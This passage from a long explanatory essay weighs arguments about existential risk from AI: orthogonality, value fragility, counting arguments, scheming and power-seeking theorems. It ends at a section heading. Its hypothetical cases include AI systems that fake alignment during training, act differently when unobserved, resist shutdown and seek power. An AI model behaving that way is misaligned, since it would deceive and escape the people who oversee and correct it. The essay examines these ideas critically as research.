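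Suppose someone thinks that an unaligned superintelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying humanity if the Tall Order is false, but only 2 per cent if it is true. If she gives the Tall Order a 20 per cent chance of being true, her overall estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 2, or about 40 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that a modest chance of the Tall Order being true removes only a modest part of the risk. Häggström used similar reasoning to conclude that some risk remains, which is a much weaker claim than that disaster is likely. His own estimate of existential risk from AI over the next hundred years was around 10 per cent.

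He also described an intermediate possibility, based on a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent's goals can be pictured as a ball that rolls over a landscape as the agent reflects. The ball can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but always rolls into the same valley if the Tall Order is right. In the intermediate case, there may be a limited number of valleys, and developers would have to start the ball on the right slope. They would have less freedom to choose a machine's values than under the orthogonality thesis, but more room for error.

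### The dopamine drip

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued against a scenario in which programmers tell a superintelligence to make people happy. The machine learns that the brain chemical dopamine is involved in pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip, ignoring their protests. Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also be clever enough to see that forcing drugs on people is not what anyone meant by making them happy. If it couldn't see that, it would make equally absurd mistakes elsewhere, and people would have little trouble stopping it.

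Loosemore also thought that such a machine would know its own reasoning could go wrong. If one line of argument conflicted with nearly everything else it knew, it should suspect the argument, just as an engineer whose calculations implied that a footbridge would weigh less than a feather would look for a mistake before building it.

The standard reply is in the title of Rob Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), which answered an earlier version of Loosemore's objection. In the formula, what people mean by "happy" belongs to the machine's predictions, P, while U defines what it tries to bring about. Loosemore showed that a superintelligence would predict accurately. It may predict with 99.9 per cent confidence that people will call the drip a horror. But if U counts only dopamine, this matters to the machine only because horrified people may resist. The engineer looks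 for the mistake because she wants the bridge to stand, but the machine has no similar reason to think it has made one.

Humans do something similar. Natural selection gave us a desire for sex because sex led to children. Biologists understand this well, but many of them still use contraception and don't consider this a mistake.

The reply works if the programmers defined the goal more crudely than the machine later came to understand it, but not if the machine's goal is to do what its makers meant. A machine with that second goal would act better as it came to understand its makers better, and the drip would be a mistake that a cleverer machine would avoid. So Loosemore and his critics were partly talking about different machines. In 2014 the crude goal seemed more realistic, because a programmer who had to write a goal into a machine before it understood anything could hardly refer to an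 understanding that didn't exist yet.

### What language models change

Language models first learn to predict text, so they already have concepts like "happy" and "fair" when developers begin to shape their behaviour.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini saw this as a reason for optimism in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program that stores its goals, plans and memories as ordinary sentences and repeatedly uses a language model to work out what to do next. Its user can write "make the residents of this care home happier" instead of defining happiness as a number, and the model's common sense will supply most of what she left out, including that the residents should agree to any changes. People can also read the stored plans and may catch a bad one before the agent carries it out.

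The evidence so far supports Loosemore's view on understanding, as GPT-4o's refusal in Thorstad's cancer test suggests. But most people who predict disaster fear indifference rather than misunderstanding, so the remaining dispute is whether a system that understands a moral instruction will be motivated to follow it.

Giving a language agent a goal in plain English doesn't settle how it will behave. The sentence "make the residents happier" affects what the agent does only because the model at its centre tends to follow such sentences. If training has given the model other tendencies, they may override the written goal when they conflict with it. Similarly, writing "puts patients first" into a nurse's job description doesn't ensure that she will.

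There is some reason to expect understanding and motivation to go together in these systems. Developers train a model to act on its moral knowledge as well as recite it, rewarding it for refusing a cruel request and for explaining the refusal. If that training has made the model try to respect people's privacy, understanding privacy better should help it do so. More capable models could therefore also behave better in the situations that training covers. The possibility claim allows for such a correlation, which would count against inferring likely hostility from the orthogonality thesis alone.

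However, when a model learns what kindness is, it also learns from the same text what cruelty is and how to inflict it effectively. The training procedure itself does not favour good values, because if a developer reversed the sign of every reward, the same procedure would strengthen the cruel answers, using the same knowledge. Dung offered some tentative reasons to think that the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence made by methods close to today's, especially reinforcement learning (training with rewards). Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 proposal to give AI systems "maternal instincts" likewise rests on the assumption that someone has to build in concern for people.

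Greater understanding also makes good answers in conversation weaker evidence of good motives. A clumsy model with bad aims would probably reveal them, but a very capable one would be able to predict which answers its examiners would approve of. Developers therefore need to see how a model behaves when doing the right thing puts it at a disadvantage and it has no sign that anyone is checking.

None of this makes bad motives likely. Showing that they are likely would require either the counting argument or evidence of what training produces. It does mean that a language model that became superintelligent would probably start with a mixture of human aims, some of them conflicting, rather than a single goal like making paperclips. Häggström's five steps don't show what such a mixture would become after long reflection, and Kant's argument gives reason to expect a good result only if Kant was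 right about reason.

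## Whether most possible goals would be bad for people

The third premise of the case for harm is that most possible goals omit what people need. The counting argument is that we should therefore expect a superintelligence to have a bad goal, just as we expect a lottery ticket to lose because most tickets do.

The inference about lottery tickets works because every ticket has the same chance of winning. Defenders and critics of the counting argument disagree mainly about whether a machine's possible goals are even roughly equally likely.

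### A map and five dials

In the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. All humans fit in a tiny circle in one corner, all biological life fits in a slightly larger circle, and the rest of the huge map is other kinds of minds. He thought two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

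He used the map to warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that aren't human. His example was old magazine covers that show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and probably never considered whether an alien would. People may be making the same mistake when they expect a superintelligence to be kind because clever people often are, or when they expect it to be vengeful.

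The range of possible goals doesn't show how likely a superintelligence is to have any one of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that civil engineers can't predict whether an arbitrary structure will hold up 30-ton vehicles, and don't need to, because they choose a design they understand. He worried about researchers who keep adding algorithms that work without deeply understanding why, and still believe the result will be friendly. The range of possible goals therefore matters only if the builders can't choose which goals the system has.

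As a toy example, suppose people need five conditions to survive: breathable air, a bearable temperature, fresh water, sunlight and farmland. Suppose also that each condition has ten possible settings, and people can live with only one of them. That makes 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations, so a superintelligence whose goal led to one of them at random would leave people alive 1 time in 100,000.

Now suppose that training gets each dial right 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The other 99,999 combinations are as deadly as before, but the combinations are no longer all equally likely.

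| Chance of getting each dial right | All of 5 dials right | All of 50 dials right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a random draw) | 0.001% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 3% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

The last column matters because a good life takes more than survival. In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future could be nearly worthless if it lacked just one of several things. A machine that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find one perfect moment and repeat it for ever. If a good future needs fifty such things, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all fifty are right is about 1 in 200.

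These figures assume that the dials are independent, which they may not be. If a single fact, such as whether the machine had learned to care about people, settled all the dials, then 90 per cent on each would mean 90 per cent overall, however many dials there were. The toy case also assumes that the machine turns every dial. The Earth's dials are at livable settings now, and a machine with no reason to change the air would leave it alone. The count therefore also depends on how many goals give a machine reasons to take over everything.

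### Random minds and built ones

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, but he rejected what he called its "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), which IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, published on its website, he complained that he could find no clear argument for it anywhere. He therefore put one together himself from four parts:

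1. A mind pulled at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. A "hard takeoff", a very fast intelligence explosion, is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect our right to exist.

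Goertzel found the first part reasonably plausible but not convincing, and agreed much less with the other three. He thought human value was fairly robust because it has changed a great deal over time and already takes many forms. This history shows that value survives the kinds of change human societies go through, but all those societies consisted of people with similar bodies and brains, so it is weaker evidence about what could be lost from a machine's values.

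Goertzel (2015) later replied to the first part in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book. He argued that people will engineer and teach the first such machines, and that later machines will descend from those, so none of them will be a random pick. He added that what is possible in principle is usually of little interest. In his example, the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it.

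Goertzel was right that nobody will draw a mind at random, but a process that isn't random may still favor goals that are bad for people. He didn't claim otherwise. When *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a 2010 post, asked the Singularity Institute to set out its reasoning with numbers, he commented that a formal version would leave a very wide spread of probabilities. He expected it to support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency.

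### What "random" means

Even the claim that a random mind would be unfriendly is less definite than it sounds. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, a triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

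- **Choose two random ends.** Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if the second end lands on the third of the circle between the other two corners. The answer is 1/3.
- **Choose a random point on a random radius,** and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is on the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
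- **Choose a random point inside the circle** and make it the middle of the chord. The chord is longer if the point falls within a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

All three methods treat every possibility as equally likely, but they divide up the possibilities differently. What counts as "a random goal" also depends on how you draw it. You could draw from all possible settings of a neural network's parameters, from all computer programs, with shorter programs more likely, or from all the aims that people mention in writing. The last method would produce many goals about common interests such as money and love, and very few about making paperclips.

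A commenter replied that nearly any way of choosing goals at random will make friendly ones very rare, unless somebody builds in a lot of specific information to favour them. For example, some of the possible settings of an enormous language model would make it a superintelligence, but only a minute fraction of those would make it friendly.

The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, since most would produce blobs of thinking tissue. Yet it isn't hard for a selection process to produce legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to find a selection process that produces "don't kill us" as dependably.

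The commenter was right that the information has to come from somewhere. Training supplies much of it, because people wrote the text and the scores often reflect what people prefer. The two sides were not far apart, since the commenter also thought training mattered. Using admittedly made-up figures, the commenter gave a random network superintelligence practically no chance of being friendly, one that had first learned to predict human text about a 20 per cent chance, and one that had further training perhaps 50 per cent. On those figures, counting possible goals gives only the starting estimate, and training accounts for nearly all of the final chance of friendliness.

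### Why neural networks don't just memorise

AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, applies the same reasoning to a question with a known answer, which is whether neural networks tend to overfit. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern, because an overfitting network can do anything on examples it hasn't seen. We should therefore expect networks to overfit if we reason by counting, but they usually learn patterns that carry over, imperfectly, to new cases.

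Belrose and Pope worked through a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. The network trained on only 992 problems. The number of rules that get all 992 right, and answer the rest in any way whatever, is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has about 430 million digits. A rule drawn at random from these would get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million problems right, by luck. The real network learned to add well enough to solve problems it had never seen.

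Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad rules. They rewarded a network for doing badly on examples outside its training set, and got versions that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These versions were often close to the good one that ordinary training finds, which scored 98.5 per cent on new examples. So training finds a good solution even though a large number of bad ones fit the data equally well.

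This is strong evidence against treating every solution that fits the data as equally likely. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compared the mistake to the creationist argument that life could never have found working proteins at random because hardly any possible proteins work. Neither natural selection nor training searches at random.

Some defenders answered that they had never meant to count rules equally. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that simpler rules correspond to more settings of a network's numbers. A network that has learned to add needs only a few of its numbers to do it and can let many others vary, while one that stores 100 million unrelated answers has to fix nearly all of them. Someone who counts settings instead of rules will therefore predict that the network learns to add, so the example of overfitting doesn't refute this version of the argument.

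When some goals are much more likely than others, though, the fact that most possible goals are bad is only weak evidence that a superintelligence would have a bad one. In a lottery with a million tickets, one ticket could still have a 50% chance of winning. Defenders of the argument need to show that training is likely to produce bad goals, or at least that it isn't likely enough to produce good ones.

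Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, tried to do this in a comment on the essay. He argued that helpfulness is one entry on a long list of possible goals that begins with aardvarks and abacuses. A design that pursues whatever goal is in a certain place is simpler to specify than one that pursues helpfulness in particular, and any goal could end up in that place. This might be right for a machine that starts from nothing, but a language model already has the concept of helpfulness before anyone trains it to be helpful, so a goal that refers to that concept may add very little complexity.

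A wrong goal can still be simpler than the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to run right instead. When they put the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training games, the agent learned to fetch the coin. This second result matters as much as the first, because countless strange rules would also have fitted those games, yet the agent learned the intended one.

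### How close is close enough

If training gets goals roughly right, the next question is whether that is good enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that Yudkowsky's examples of fragility show only that value doesn't survive losing one of its components. Human faces are fragile in that sense too, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and somebody writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace guessed that the plan in 2009 was closer to writing the values down, and that people had kept the conclusion after the method changed.

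The difference matters even if value multiplies, as the fragility thesis suggests. Suppose the worth of a future is the product of five components, each between 0 and 1. If one component is 0, the product is 0, but if all five are 10 per cent too low, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. This is the same figure as before, but here it means that the future is certain to have 59 per cent of the possible value, not that there is a 41 per cent chance of disaster.

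Grace used d for the distance between an AI's values and the values its makers trained it to have. This distance doesn't have to be zero. People's values differ from each other, and one person might reach different values depending on how a long period of reflection went. A future shaped by an AI whose values differed from yours by a similar amount would be no worse for you than one shaped by other people. Incentives allow d to be somewhat larger, since even nasty people mostly behave when it's in their interest, although she thought incentives would help less with very capable machines. She also couldn't describe any slight difference in values that would clearly be a catastrophe.

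The comparison with faces has a weakness. A face generator usually produces typical faces, but if you searched all possible images for the one that a face-recognition program scored highest, you might get something that no person would recognise as a face. Belrose and Pope gave a similar example of a hospital system that produces many possible plans for an operation, uses a second program to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expected that, with enough plans to choose from, the system would tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate.

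They used this example to argue that a system with a simple inner objective wouldn't hack computers or blackmail anyone to achieve it. Even if that's right, the patients still don't get their operations. A learned value can be very close to ours in ordinary cases but far from ours in the case that scores highest. So the harder the machine searches for extremes, the smaller d needs to be, and Grace's argument is stronger for a machine that behaves as people typically would than for one that maximises a learned score.

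Grace also named an exception of her own, which is that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its makers want. Its real values could be nearly anything, so d could be enormous without anybody noticing.

### Spies in the ministry

Carlsmith examined this possibility in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer, roughly, is an AI system that behaves well in training because doing so will help it pursue some other goal later. A foreign spy working as a clerk in a ministry may do the filing carefully for a similar reason.

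His "strict" counting argument, as Belrose and Pope quoted it, goes like this:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward, because it behaves well as a means to that goal.
3. So more of the possible systems that get high reward are schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training should therefore be expected to select a schemer.

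Counting possible goals is a poor way to judge which are likely, as the ministry example shows. A loyal clerk serves one country, while a spy could work for any of nearly 200 others, so the same counting would imply that almost every clerk is a spy. Most clerks are loyal because of how people come to work in ministries, and because spying takes effort and skill that filing doesn't.

Carlsmith put more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument. He argued that a model could become a schemer in many ways and still get high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some further reason to think training won't produce one. He admitted that this was "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning gives the wrong answer about overfitting.

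But scheming is harder to detect than overfitting. Researchers detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples, where an overfitted network does badly. A competent schemer would do well on them, because doing well would serve its goals. The long record of networks that did well on new examples is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting. Most of that record also comes from systems that could not have schemed, because they had no information about being trained.

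Belrose and Pope offered further reasons to think that training avoids schemers. Networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. Scheming also seems to need long chains of if-then reasoning, which they thought would be hard to fit into networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. Byrnes granted that deceiving takes extra computation, because the system has to track both the truth and its false story. He thought this counted for little, since anyone discussing a powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive. But the ability to deceive doesn't seem enough to make scheming likely, since most adults can lie fluently and we don't conclude that each of them is probably living under a false identity.

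The underlying disagreement is about what a goal is. Some descriptions of schemers assume that a system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever is in it, so that you could swap the goal without changing anything else. In that case it might make sense to ask which goal training will put in the slot. Belrose and Pope thought instead that a network learns many habits, each triggered by certain situations, and that "goal" is our name for a pattern in them. On their view, training shapes the habits directly, so there is no separate goal to be selected at random. They added that a fully replaceable goal would be inefficient, because the system would have to keep knowledge that is useful only for goals it doesn't have.

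This probably describes today's models better than the goal slot does, but it is less clear that this will remain true. A system that works on one project for months has to keep its many habits working toward the same end, and whatever keeps them doing so would be much like a goal. Belrose and Pope also called it an open question which of a model's conflicting patterns would control its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with their estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1 per cent chance or less of arising spontaneously.

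### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument its best-known recent form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, their main thesis is that if developers train future AI systems by methods like today's, the systems will have preferences very different from ours, and once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The book's website gives a short answer to why an AI would aim at anything other than what its makers trained it to pursue: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

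To support this, they compared training with evolution. Evolution favoured spreading genes but gave people a desire for sex, which reliably led to children only until people had contraception. If a high score in training corresponds to reproduction, an AI might similarly end up wanting things that went along with a high score during training but stop going along with one once the AI has new options.

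*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the two never state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could disprove. The evolutionary example is still evidence, and better evidence than counting possible goals, because it concerns a process that shaped minds by their results. It shows that such a process can produce a mind that doesn't want what the process selected for, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

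Evolution also differs from training in ways that mostly favour the developers. Evolution could change brains only through genes, while developers repeatedly adjust every number in the model. They can also add examples of the situations in which it goes wrong, such as by moving the coin during training, whereas our ancestors never encountered contraceptive pills. Our ancestors could hardly have wanted to spread their genes, because they had no idea what a gene was, but a language model does have the idea of human welfare. Evolution also partly succeeded, since many parents would die for their children, which is much closer to the goal of spreading genes than a love of paperclips would be.

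On the other side, developers can only correct failures in situations they have thought of and can stage. Belrose and Pope discussed the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at little black dots, which in nature are often flies, is aiming at flies or at dots. They answered that there is no precise fact about this, and that a selection process only has to produce a frog that behaves well wherever it is likely to be. That is enough for a frog in a pond, but if somebody blew specks of soot past it, it would snap at those too, whatever we called its goal. A superintelligence would almost at once face situations unlike those in its training, because it would invent things as new to that training as the contraceptive pill was to human evolution.

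### What evidence would decide it

Most possible goals would probably be bad for people, on most ways of sampling them that don't already favour people. But this plain count gives almost no support to a forecast about trained systems. Only the weighted count, the hazy argument about schemers and the comparison with evolution could support such a forecast, and all three depend on facts about training that people can investigate.

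One such fact is whether errors become smaller and rarer as training becomes more varied, as they did with the coin. If a few new examples keep correcting behaviour in many situations outside the training data, then training is finding the intended pattern, and Grace's d is shrinking. If each new example fixes only its own case, the developers' task is more like setting fifty separate dials.

Another question is whether a system still behaves well when it has good reason to believe nobody is checking, which distinguishes a loyal system from one that only pretends to be loyal. This gets harder to find out as systems get better at recognising tests.

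Researchers could also look for the goal slot, which would be something inside a model that stays the same across very different tasks and that can be changed to redirect the model's behaviour without affecting its skills. If they found one, it would make sense to ask how training fills it. If they found only a collection of habits, the argument over schemers would matter much less, and the important question would be which habits determine behaviour when they conflict.

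The hardest thing to establish is how a system will behave when it gains options it never had in training. Somebody who studied people 10,000 years ago, before modern contraception, would have seen that sex led to children and might reasonably have concluded that evolution had produced what it selected for. Nobody can fully test a superintelligence in this way without first giving it the power. The nearest substitute is to watch whether each generation of weaker systems behaves better or worse as its options grow.

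## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

The fourth premise of the case for harm is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. If this were true of nearly every goal, we could predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal. Similarly, you can be fairly sure that a stranger on a railway platform wants to keep his wallet, even if you don't know where he is going.

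### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected advanced systems to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and stop anyone from changing their goals. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts it, so a drive need not involve feeling. A system could protect itself by running copies in distant places or hiring outsiders to act for it.

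Bostrom's similar list in *The Superintelligent Will* included self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Stuart Russell illustrated the first item with a robot that has to fetch the coffee. It can't do that if it stops working, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the planet into computers to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

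There are exceptions. A machine whose goal was to be off would not resist the off switch. Russell and his collaborators described a more useful exception, which is a machine that wants whatever its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. If the owner reaches for the switch, she probably has a good reason, so the machine should let her.

Bostrom reasoned that because these means would help with many goals, many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad separated the claims that power would help, that agents will seek it, and that they will seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Bostrom's reasoning treats the first two as one. A spare battery would help the coffee robot, and control of the world's coffee supply might help it a little more, but it is much less obvious that the robot would try to gain that control.

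### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace such examples with a proof. They modelled the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which is much like a board game for one player:

- The world has a finite number of states, like the squares on a board.
- In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is. Chance may also play a part.
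- A reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent collects each time step it is there.
- A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A policy tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy makes the total discounted reward as large as possible. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 2. If γ is 0.99, it adds up to 100. A far-sighted agent, with γ close to 1, therefore gets far more of its total from where it ends up than from what it collects on the way.

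Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measured the power of a state s by

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and the average is over the reward functions it might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction at the front rescales the result so that staying forever in a state with reward r counts as r.

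Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After a permanent shutdown the agent can only stay where it is, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. If the agent is far-sighted and can stay permanently in either of two states, its power is about 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. With n states to choose from, its power is about n/(n + 1).

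The claim that optimal policies "tend" to seek power needs careful definition, since there are infinitely many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explained the idea using a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so an agent that maximises value survives in the other four. The particular numbers don't matter, because whenever death has the highest value, swapping its value with the cherry's or with the apple's gives two arrangements in which survival is best.

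"Most reward functions" means most of these rearrangements. Suppose the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain further conditions, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as the second. Shutdown leaves only one future open, so a far-sighted agent will usually do better by avoiding it. Turner and Tadepalli added that the majority grows with the number of alternatives. If there are nine other outcomes for every one that involves shutdown, at least nine rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours shutdown.

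The choice that leads to more power is not always the best one, so this result is not true by definition. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, yet going north is the best first move for only a third of random reward functions. The north-east route already reaches most of the places the agent might want to go, so for most goals, going north for the extra power would take longer.

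### Ten end states and ninety ways to count sheep

Suppose a far-sighted agent can settle permanently in any of ten end states, one of which is shutdown, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. All ten states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent avoids shutdown 90 per cent of the time.

We can make the machine almost harmless by giving it more ways to do nothing. Suppose we add ninety end states in which it counts sheep for ever, each with sheep of a slightly different colour. If the rewards for these states come from the same random draw as the others, the machine counts sheep 90 per cent of the time, shuts down 1 per cent of the time and chooses one of the nine original alternatives only 9 per cent of the time.

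In a version of his Dreamland objection, Thorstad imagined replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the reasoning behind the theorem, most agents would go there. If defenders of the theorem accept this, the danger is easy to fix, because developers only need to tell the machine about Dreamland.

Defenders can reply that no sophisticated agent would care about the colour of the sheep, so it would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad had a good deal of sympathy with this reply. But it means that the number of states tells us little until we know which differences the agent cares about. The percentages depend heavily on this:

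| Rewards of the sheep-counting states | Shuts down | Counts sheep | Chooses one of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such states | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| A separate draw for each | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| One draw shared by all ninety | 9% | 9% | 82% |

The objection is right that the number of states depends on how we describe the world. We could describe shutdown as a thousand states, one for each position of the robot's arm.

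It doesn't refute Russell's coffee example, which doesn't rely on counting. If a machine wants something to happen in the outside world, such as clean rivers or more paperclips, then counting sheep and shutting down are both bad for its goal, however many varieties of each there are. So the case for avoiding shutdown is stronger for machines with goals about the outside world than for machines with goals drawn at random. Whether developers will build machines with such goals, and how strongly the machines will hold them, depends on training.

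### What a count of goals leaves out

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the result does not require perfectly optimal agents. It applies to methods of making decisions that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a method's settings can redirect it from one outcome to several others. The result doesn't apply to a program that always chooses death, whatever its settings, because that program isn't retargetable.

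They illustrated this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other treasure. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards the programmers attach to the treasure. A better algorithm can learn to find treasure elsewhere, and because there is far more outside the first room than inside it, the algorithm learns to leave under most ways of assigning rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will, under most reward settings, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

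But if developers can redirect a method toward many outcomes, they can also direct it toward the one they want. The count covers every way the rewards could be set, whereas developers choose one setting and test the result. Turner and colleagues made a similar point about their own theorem. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

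Thorstad objected that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If somebody swapped these numbers, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange his four values would make some crime his favourite option, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make him any more dangerous.

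Thorstad's objection seems right. Concluding that a superintelligence would probably seek power because so many goals would give it a reason to is like concluding that most clerks are spies because a spy could work for so many countries. But we trust Thorstad with old ladies because we know a lot about how people acquire their values, and we know much less about how a superintelligence would acquire its own. His objection removes a reason to expect hostility, though to be confident that a superintelligence would be safe, we would need evidence about its training.

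### Agents that have been through training

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner later argued that training with reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to get reward. The reward adjusts the network, much as praise might shape a child's habits without making her seek praise as an adult. The theorem is about the best way to maximise a reward function, so it doesn't directly show what a trained network will do. Turner and colleagues had also warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results did not prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

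Krakovna and Kramar tried to bridge part of this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered an agent that has finished training and enters an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They called a goal "training-compatible" if the agent's behaviour in training was the best way to pursue it. For example, when the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" were training-compatible.

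Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any training-compatible goal that makes shutdown the best choice in the new situation.
2. Pick another unfamiliar state, one that the agent could keep returning to, and swap its reward with the reward for shutdown.
3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits its training just as well as the old one.
4. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the other state's reward again and again. If it is far-sighted enough, the new goal makes carrying on the better choice.
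5. If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour carrying on. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With nine such states the figure is 90 per cent, the same as in the case with ten end states. Good behaviour in training doesn't lower it, because these goals differ only in situations that training never covered.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assumed that the world has finitely many states and actions, that the agent is far-sighted, and that once it enters the new situation it can't return to any state it saw in training. They also assumed that rewards are never negative, because an agent that expected only negative rewards might prefer to be switched off. Finally, they assumed that the agent learns a goal, which is a separate question, and that this goal is drawn at random from all the goals compatible with its training.

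The result depends mostly on that last assumption, which means that training teaches the agent nothing about which unfamiliar states are good. The network that learned to add and the agent that learned to fetch the coin both did far better in new cases than we would expect from a random draw. So the proof shows what would happen if training gave the agent no guidance about new situations. The closer training comes to teaching a general rule, such as "stop when people ask you to", the less we can learn from the figure of n/(n + 1).

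*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests a way for trained systems to become power-seeking even if their goals aren't drawn at random. Suppose a system already has a misaligned goal that extends well beyond its current task, and it behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would strengthen the goal behind it. Once the system noticed that training had ended, it would seek power more directly.

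If this happened, it would support the claim that trained agents will actually seek power, which counting reward functions can't do. But while it explains how a misaligned goal might survive training, it gives much less reason to think that the system will have one to begin with.

### Gallow's biases and Tarsney's random agent

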